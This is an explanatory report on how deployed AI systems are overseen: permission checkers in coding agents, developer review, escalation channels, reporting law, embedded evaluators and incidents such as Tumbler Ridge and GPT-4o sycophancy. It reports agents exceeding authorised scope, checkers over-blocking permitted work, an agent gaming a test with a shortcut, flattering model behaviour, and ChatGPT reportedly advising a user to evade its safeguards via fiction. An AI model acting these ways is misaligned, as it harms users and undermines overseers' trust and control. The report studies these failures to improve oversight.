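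When the software blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, so after a false alarm the agent usually needs only one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software returns decisions to the user, or ends the process if the agent is running unattended. But the user may not have been paying attention for hours, and has to work out what the agent was trying to do before judging whether it should continue.

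### When the user never states the limits

Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous, but many harmful actions look ordinary and are wrong only because they affect something the user had no right or wish to change. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks of this kind. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files in a certain range and doesn't mention that some belong to a colleague.

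The three products' automatic checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond what the task allowed. They also blocked 10% to 37% of permitted actions, and showed no clear ability to tell permitted actions from forbidden ones. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had looked up contained the rule that made the action wrong. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, for example that the agent may delete only the user's own files, and resubmitted the same actions.

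| | Forbidden actions approved, limits unstated | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, limits unstated | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

A single sentence reduced both approvals of forbidden actions and blocks of permitted ones, which changing the model did not reliably do. In Claude Code, a stronger model cut approvals of forbidden actions from 10 to 1, but only because it refused to give a verdict in the slower second stage and the product treats a refusal as a block. The stronger model also blocked far more permitted actions.

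When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 attempts. Preventing forbidden actions is better than catching them afterwards, and a company can do this by writing down what an agent may touch before the work starts. However, Yang and colleagues took their limits from the benchmark's answer key, so those limits were always correct and complete, while limits written by a manager might not be. The benchmark's requests are also deliberately vague, so the high failure rates don't describe ordinary use.

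When the checker had the rule, it still approved some forbidden actions. Codex's checker rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, but approved 16 of them, mostly on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible. Claude Code's checker was also inconsistent, approving 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 forbidden actions on three occasions. A company that tests a checker only once may underestimate how often it will approve forbidden actions in use.

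The missing rules also suggest that people could still help when they know something the classifier doesn't. The Pennsylvania hotline staff corrected a faulty risk score because they had information that the tool lacked. A developer usually knows which files are hers, so an approval prompt that named the files' owner would let her use that knowledge. If the prompt shows only a raw command with a job number in it, she may have no more to go on than the classifier does.

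### How developers supervise agents

Permission prompts are only one way to supervise an agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes four kinds of oversight, based on interviews with 17 developers who regularly used agents. Before giving the agent a task, developers set its permissions and standing instructions. They then planned the task with it, often splitting the work into small pieces. A few watched the agent work. Once it had finished, the developers reviewed the result.

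Most developers never followed the agent's reasoning as it worked, and the rest looked only briefly. This was tolerable for small tasks because the agent finished quickly. The developers put more effort into planning, since a good plan saves repairs later. This fits Anthropic's data, in which 39% of plans were rejected.

Developers relied on shortcuts when reviewing the agent's finished work. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, and they skimmed its summaries for anything odd. When the work was unfamiliar to them, they tended to trust the agent, and one had shipped a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. They also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to read the code.

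Dhanorkar and colleagues reasonably regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read, but each one can fail. An agent can depart from its plan, and tests check only what somebody thought to test. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, both may reflect the same misunderstanding of the task. The researchers interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviews show how experienced users supervised small tasks, but users who leave an agent running overnight probably supervise it differently.

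Samir Passi, one of the three researchers, also worked on the Data & Society fieldwork, which followed scientists testing agents on routine laboratory analysis. In Passi and Singh's terms, a person needs knowledge, observation and control before intervention, the fourth part of oversight, can do much good. An approval button and the 20-block limit are both interventions.

An AI agent can pass a test even when its method is wrong. In one laboratory case, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly with plenty of data to represent all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. A different fly could have produced a badly wrong answer.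 The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

Reviewing the steps can be slow. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, about 7,200 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The lead researcher in the laboratory preferred a single check. When an agent analysed how flies walk, he plotted the positions of a left and a right leg over time. The two lines should rise and fall in turn, and if they didn't, he knew an earlier step had gone wrong. The retailer could similarly check its refund chatbot by plotting daily refunds against daily returns.

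Some errors could also be invisible in the plot. An agent that moved data between two programming languages that start counting from different numbers could shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looked right. The fieldwork comes from one laboratory and gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

### How much companies leave unreviewed

Some companies are already deciding which actions need no human approval. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents said they allowed some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year. In August the figure was 56%. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20%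 to 42%.

A fall of 19 points in a month is large for a change of policy, and may partly reflect who answered the surveys. They reached different, self-selected groups of readers, with only 140 respondents in August, and senior buyers made up more of the second group. Plumb notes that the share also fell among those buyers, from 88% to 61%. But reported use of OpenAI's testing tools nearly doubled in the same month, from 31% to 59%, which suggests that the two groups differed in other ways. The August figures are more useful as a rough picture of a divided market, in which about a third of the organisations with agents already allowed some unreviewed changes, generally low-risk ones.

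Those respondents had reason to be cautious. Among organisations that test their AI before release, 61% said that in the past year at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. The survey doesn't include the number of releases that went well, so the 61% isn't the share of releases that failed, but it is a reason not to treat passing tests as proof that a system will work after release.

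A company can also stop requiring human approval without deciding to. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later version extended that default to every plan. Administrators can choose another default or turn the mode off, and Anthropic promised to email administrators at large customers before the change. But if nobody acts on the email, an AI inventory entry such as "a person approves each command" may be wrong after a routine update.

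*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of what happens when review falls behind. The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44 code changes a month, up from 21. The company's total volume of changes tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by 50%.

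| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Changes that an automated tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

For every 100 changes the company handled at the start, it handled about 310 by the end. Of these, the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. Each reviewer commented on about as many changes as before but approved twice as many without comment.

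The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This evidence against a sudden collapse in quality supports the case for letting software do more of the checking. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss untraced defects, service failures and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit what its developers could spend on the tools.

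Human review is declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public AI projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed a smaller share of changes with traces of AI authorship than of other changes, by a median of 8 percentage points. He et al. found no such gap between AI-written and other changes by the same developer in the same month, but human review declined for all changes in their company.

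A code change usually waits in a queue before it takes effect, and the company keeps the previous version, so an engineer can often restore the old code in minutes if a bad change gets through. If an agent emails customer records to the wrong address, nobody can undo it. The company's steady reversal rate is therefore a reason to relax human review of changes that staff can undo, but little reason to relax it for actions they can't.

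## How escalation channels are built, and what is known about internal reporting

A classifier can block a single command and a reviewer can refuse a single refund, but neither can usually switch off the system that keeps producing them, so warnings have to reach someone with the authority to do so. Companies need separate channels for warnings from monitoring systems, from reviewers, and from employees who think managers are ignoring a problem.

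### Three channels

The table gives invented rules that the online retailer might write for its refund chatbot.

| | Monitor to reviewer | Reviewer to someone with stop authority | Employee past management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Refunds in an hour reach three times the usual number | The same fault in five cases in a day, or any risk of injury | A manager ignored a warning, or is part of the problem |
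| Time limit | One hour | Four hours, then the refund function switches off | Acknowledgement in a week, an answer in three months |
| Who decides | The reviewer on duty | The head of risk, who has no sales target | A board member or an outside investigator |
| What the company records | The alert, the evidence and the reviewer's answer | The reviewer's own words, the decision and the reasons | The report, the investigation and the outcome |
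| If the decision-maker disagrees | The alert closes, and a colleague rechecks a sample of closed alerts | The reviewer can appeal to the review committee | The employee can go to a regulator or, in some cases, the public |

The retailer's rules switch the chatbot off if nobody answers the message. If it kept running by default, a manager who wanted it to continue would only have to leave the message unread. Suppose the 4,000 fraudulent refunds were worth £50 each and came at a steady rate over a 48-hour weekend, for a loss of £200,000. If the reviewer had one hour to answer and the head of risk had another four, the shutdown would limit the loss to about 420 refunds, or £21,000.

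The record matters most when the head of risk refuses to act. If the head of risk has to sign a statement of reasons, the log will show that the reviewer raised the problem and who overruled the warning. That makes it harder to blame the reviewer later for a failure they had little control over, a position Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". Keeping the reviewer's own words also helps, because each manager who summarises a warning can soften it.

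The employee channel is too slow for an emergency because an investigator has to establish the facts, often without knowing who made the report. A company that accepts anonymous reports also needs a way to send questions back to the person who reported. The channel suits problems that last for months, such as a target of two minutes per refund that makes proper review impossible.

### Where to set the threshold

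Monitors of very large services have to find extremely rare events. Suppose 100 of a chat service's 100 million users are planning real violence in a given month. A detector scores every user's conversations, and the company sets the score above which a person reviews the case. The detection and false alarm rates below are invented.

| Threshold | Real threats found | Real threats missed | False referrals | Full-time reviewers needed, at ten minutes per case |
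|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 20 | 80 | 1,000 | 1 |
| High | 50 | 50 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Middle | 80 | 20 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Low | 95 | 5 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

At the low threshold, the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless users, or a million people out of 100 million. Each step down in threshold also adds more false referrals for every extra threat found: 300 from very high to high, 3,000 from high to middle, and 60,000 from middle to low.

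Reviewers then have to pick out the real cases. At the middle threshold, suppose they pass on 80% of the flagged threats that are real and 1% of those that are false. That sends 64 real cases and 1,000 false ones to a safety manager, who decides whether to call the police. If she reports 75% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones, the police hear about 48 of the 100 real threats, along with 50 people who planned nothing.

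Random checks of unflagged users won't reveal the missed cases, since a sample of 10,000 would contain an average of 0.002 real threats. The company mostly learns of a missed case when someone gets hurt. In 2025, OpenAI had to make this kind of decision about the account of a user who carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada months later.

A company can ease the choice by attaching different actions to different scores. A moderate score could prompt a person to review the conversation, while only a specific plan with a named target would justify a call to the police. A company that uses one threshold for both actions will give its reviewers either more conversations than they can handle or almost none.

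### What the law requires

The EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to act on some warnings, though not before December 2027. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. A deployer that identifies a serious incident, such as a death or a serious breach of rights, must tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities. Article 73 gives providers up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

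The Act doesn't specify who in the company decides whether to suspend the system, so a deployer could leave that decision to a manager whose bonus depends on the system.

Since August 2026, the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has protected employees who report breaches of the AI Act, under Article 87 of the Act. The directive requires employers with at least 50 workers to run a confidential internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Employees may also go straight to the authorities. They can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if the public faces imminent danger. If an employer punishes someone who made a report, it has to prove that it had another reason.

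The directive protects reports of unlawful conduct, which leaves a gap while parts of the AI Act are on hold. An employee who warns today that nobody competent oversees a CV-sorting tool is not yet reporting a breach of Article 26, though she might be reporting a breach of data protection law, which it also covers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must let certain employees report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law anonymously. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

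SB 53's anonymous channel covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A sales engineer who notices something alarming is not covered, although California's general whistleblower law may protect her. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so it was not designed for systems such as refund chatbots.

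Both laws support the slow employee channel more than the fast ones, and neither requires the retailer to give a reviewer the phone number of someone who can switch off the chatbot.

### Two company policies

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. Under it, staff can take a concern to a manager, the human resources or legal teams, or an anonymous hotline. The policy bans retaliation and states that confidentiality agreements don't stop employees from reporting to government agencies.

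The version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic adopted the same month had a narrower channel. Staff could anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, that the company might be breaking it. Reports about that officer's own conduct went to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

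Anthropic's reporting route to the board addresses a problem that many hotlines ignore, which is that the person who receives reports may be the subject of one. But a channel for reporting breaches of a policy is poorly suited to objections to the policy itself. An employee who thought it was dangerous to drop the pause commitments in February 2026 would have had no breach to report, because the company changed its rules openly.

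### Do companies with more reports do better?

The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch published the largest study of internal reporting in the *Journal of Accounting Research* in 2020. They used more than a million records from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting hotlines for other firms. The records covered over 1,000 publicly traded US companies between 2004 and 2017. Stubben and Welch compared how heavily each company used its reporting system with the lawsuits and fines it later faced, adjusting for differences such as company size.

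An increase of one standard deviation in the use of internal reporting systems was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years. That increase is roughly the difference between an average company and one whose system is used more than those of five-sixths of the others.

This pattern has several possible explanations. Managers may have heard about problems early and fixed them. Or employees may report more at companies where managers already listen, and those companies may get into less trouble for other reasons. Lawsuits may also reduce reporting, because a company facing several of them may discourage staff from putting complaints in writing. All the companies in the data had a hotline, so the study can't show what happens when a company installs one. A company could test that by opening its hotline in some divisions, chosen at random,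 a year before the others.

Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of harm because, for example, job applicants wrongly rejected by a CV-screening tool rarely learn enough to sue. The reports in the study covered all kinds of misconduct, and most of the study period came before companies used generative AI, so the finding applies to AI only by analogy.

Companies have good reason not to be reassured when a hotline receives few reports. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, found in the 1990s that hospital wards with more open leaders recorded more medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to report them. Similarly, a retailer that receives no reports about its chatbot may have a good chatbot, or its staff may be afraid to report problems.

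### Retaliation and silence

Many employees keep quiet about problems at work. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, and 85% recalled at least once feeling unable to raise an important issue with a boss. They worried about being seen as troublemakers and about damaging relationships, and some thought that speaking up would change nothing. The sample is too small to represent a workforce, but the last reason suggests that anonymity alone won't get employees to speak up, and that they also need to see that earlier reports led to changes.

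Employees' fear of retaliation is partly justified. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies in a 2010 paper. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. These were major scandals that became public, so the figure is weak evidence of what happens to someone who quietly reports a faulty risk score.

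Survey estimates of how often ordinary workers face retaliation for reporting misconduct vary widely. In surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US membership body, 44% of Americans who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation in 2017, and 79% said so in 2020. A real increase that large in three years seems unlikely, so some of it may come from differences in how retaliation was defined or who was surveyed.

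There is less evidence on AI workers. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. They probably feared consequences, but people with a grievance are more likely to sign such a letter, so it can't show how common that fear was.

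In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The alleged breach was sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to earlier press reports summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). The three deny mishandling sensitive information. In an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, they wrote that the company's messages about the firing had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI denied punishing them for raising concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

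Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. The case also shows a limit of SB 53, which protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to a nonprofit. Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, the researchers' colleagues now have to consider the risk of dismissal when deciding whether to call an outside expert.

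### Outside assessors as another route

Some AI developers have started to let outside experts work inside the company, where they can see problems for themselves and hear from staff. Previously, outsiders mostly tested the models. For example, OpenAI describes giving outside laboratories early and near-final versions of its o3 model in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model can't show how its developer responds to alarming behaviour. It also argues that such testing could not have caught the 2026 attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo does this kind of work, so it gains if companies accept the argument.

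On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of these arrangements differ a good deal, and the table compares Apollo Research's at OpenAI with METR's at Anthropic, which Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describe.

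| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Free with pre-approved staff; if others approach, OpenAI must be told before any substantive talk |
| What the company can remove | Material in set categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture; Anthropic decides what fits | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
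| What the assessor can reveal about cuts | That Anthropic made them, and whether they seem justified | How they affect its conclusions |

The rules on talking to staff determine whether an assessor can serve as an escalation channel. An Anthropic employee with a worry can walk over to METR's desks. At OpenAI, an employee who isn't on the approved list can't have a substantive conversation with Apollo Research without the company knowing, which defeats the purpose if she is worried about the company's response. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits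 an essential part of the deal.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff who are not on the list.

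METR's early work at Anthropic shows that a company can withhold important evidence through redaction even without a veto. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic block the whole review, and Anthropic removed nothing. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from that assessment, a broader right than the set categories in the table, and said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

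A British parliamentary committee then wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not provide the full report or the missing information, and added, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Competitors could probably use some of what Anthropic withheld. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on a question where, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

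METR has publicly contradicted its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR had no power to make Anthropic act on this disagreement.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks this lack of power is decisive. He argues that METR is too small and too close socially to AI company staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners are backed by a regulator that can penalise the bank. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms. Its promise not to veto METR's findings answers part of his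 complaint, but not the point about revocation. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which the nonprofit's assessors can take disputes directly to the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. Transluce will also send the committee its complete findings. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a model's release. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI decides whether to grant its requests for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce finds something dangerous in an internal model, its warning can therefore reach people with the power to act on it, but the public might never learn whether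 they did.

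## Cases in which a warning reached decision-makers

An escalation channel can carry a warning to someone with the authority to stop a system, but that person still has to decide whether to act on it. Most of the cases below ended in deaths, lawsuits or embarrassment, but in two an AI developer held back a model.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged her account and sent it to human reviewers. They had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the company should refer her to the police, according to a letter from its vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

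About a dozen employees discussed the case, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged senior managers to call the police, but management decided against it. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and that Van Rootselaar's activity did not meet that standard.

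On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. She injured about two dozen other people.

Nearly eight months separated the ban from the shooting, so even a reviewer who had predicted the exact date could have concluded in June that the attack wasn't imminent. Police can do more with eight months' notice than with an hour's, so a rule that requires imminence excludes some of the most useful warnings. OpenAI had reasons for a strict rule, since under a looser one it would report more harmless users to the police.

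After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account and went on using ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who came back, but O'Leary wrote that the company found the second account only after the attacker's name became public.

### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary told the minister in a letter sent 16 days after the shooting that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria. A case could now qualify even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts helped with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on the thresholds in its automated systems. She wrote that under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

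O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago", which suggests that OpenAI had started to revise its criteria before the shooting. If the looser criteria were in force by early February, someone reviewing the old bans could have found this account and called the police. O'Leary's letter gives no exact date, so this may not have been possible. But any company that changes a threshold has to decide whether to apply the new one to closed cases. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said OpenAI would apply its new criteria to old flagged cases. The company did not confirm this when asked, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

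In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*.

Later that month the company described its process in *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026). Trained staff assess each flagged account in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to judge the overall risk. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk. That wording is unchanged, but the company now accepts a wider range of evidence that a risk meets it. OpenAI does not say in the post who makes the final decision.

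### What the lawsuits allege

The main dispute in the lawsuits is who made the decision. Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, and 30 more people who were at the school, including students and teachers, sued in September. They allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the chats a credible threat against real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the September complaints add that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled the investigators. The complaints name the team's head, Chris Lehane, and allege that Altman ratified the decision.

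The complaints make the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something the plaintiffs believe but can't yet prove. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the original decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that politics and public relations play no role in such cases. In the statement as Bond quotes it, he doesn't say whether investigators recommended a referral.

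British Columbia's government filed its own suit on 21 September, similarly alleging that leadership refused the review team's advice and arguing that one phone call could have prevented the killings. Weichel (2026) notes in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that no court has tested these allegations. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they involve its police, mental health services, schools and firearms rules. It may also be hard to prove what a call would have achieved, since the police would have had to find the right person and have grounds to act.

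The system flagged the account, people reviewed it, and OpenAI banned it without telling the police. The account of the internal debate comes from the *Journal*'s reporting. OpenAI denies the allegation that public relations staff overruled the investigators.

What OpenAI should fix depends on which explanation is right. If managers applied an overly strict rule in good faith, the looser criteria deal with much of the problem. If executives overrode the investigators to protect the company's image, new criteria will help much less, because executives could override those too. The investigators would then need the power to call the police themselves, or a rule requiring anyone who overrules them to sign a written explanation.

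On 3 December, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in San Francisco, ordered that the chat logs be released on 8 December, except for material on weapons and explosives. OpenAI had fought to keep them sealed, according to The Canadian Press's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs should show how specific the threats were, and therefore whether the June decision was reasonable under the old rule. They won't show who made the decision, because that would take internal messages or testimony.

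The logs may also contain evidence of a fault in ChatGPT that the original review was not set up to find. The Canadian Press cites articles in *Mother Jones*, based partly on unnamed sources, which report that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made and told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting shootings as fiction. Corley wrote that ChatGPT's replies to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems are a central issue in the lawsuits. O'Leary's account of the 2025 review covers only what to do about the user. If the reports are right, banning her account would have left the fault in place for everyone else.

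Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a separate California lawsuit in which a woman says that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after a flag for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that human reviewers restored it the next day. She says the logs included the names of people he was targeting. Police later arrested him, and he faced charges over bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. If her account is accurate, the human reviewers reversed a correct automatic block.

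Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that only people who profit from these safety systems are looking at them. Eby wants a national standard for when AI companies must alert the police. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, complains that proposals to restrict access to chatbots would still leave companies with no rule for what to do when they detect alarming behaviour.

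### GPT-4o and the testers who thought it felt off

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is easier to reconstruct because the company soon published an unusually frank account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025). The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests on the new version and had experienced staff chat with it for a "vibe check". It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The new version did well on the automated tests, and the users liked it. Some of the expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could confirm or refute this.

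OpenAI trusted two sets of favourable numbers over a hunch and completed the launch on Friday 25 April, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. It began a full withdrawal on Monday, which took about a day.

The A/B test was a poor check on flattery. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the model on, and it believes this helped make the model more agreeable. It then used the same kind of ratings in the A/B test to judge the model. If people reward flattery, training on their ratings will produce more of it, and the resulting model will score well on a test based on those ratings. The expert testers were the only check that didn't depend on whether users were pleased.

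Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a somewhat harsher account in the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss the update's sycophancy before the launch. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, where some testers were more worried about tone and style. These accounts could both be true if the discussion never became part of the formal test results, but that would mean the company had a problem with its records as well as its judgement. Four employees also told the *Times* that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back each day, a figure the product team cared about.

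OpenAI said it would treat personality, deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch, and would act on qualitative warnings even when A/B results looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates. These changes address the failure because they give testers' concerns some formal weight against favourable metrics.

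OpenAI went back to a March version of ChatGPT that Sam Altman had also described as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. In August it released GPT-5, which outside experts judged safer for people in distress. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

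### Meta's approved standards

Meta's approval process approved an unsafe rule. In August 2025, Reuters described *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal document of more than 200 pages on what the company's chatbots could say. It allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child and to describe a child as attractive, but prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

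Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman said they were mistakes that contradicted the company's policies. Several departments had signed the document, so they either missed the passages, noticed them but didn't object, or thought them acceptable. An auditor who checked only for signatures would have found nothing wrong. Staff and contractors were supposed to use the standards to judge the chatbots' answers, so this was not quite symbolic compliance, but a reviewer who followed the standards carefully would have approved the conversations that most needed to be stopped.

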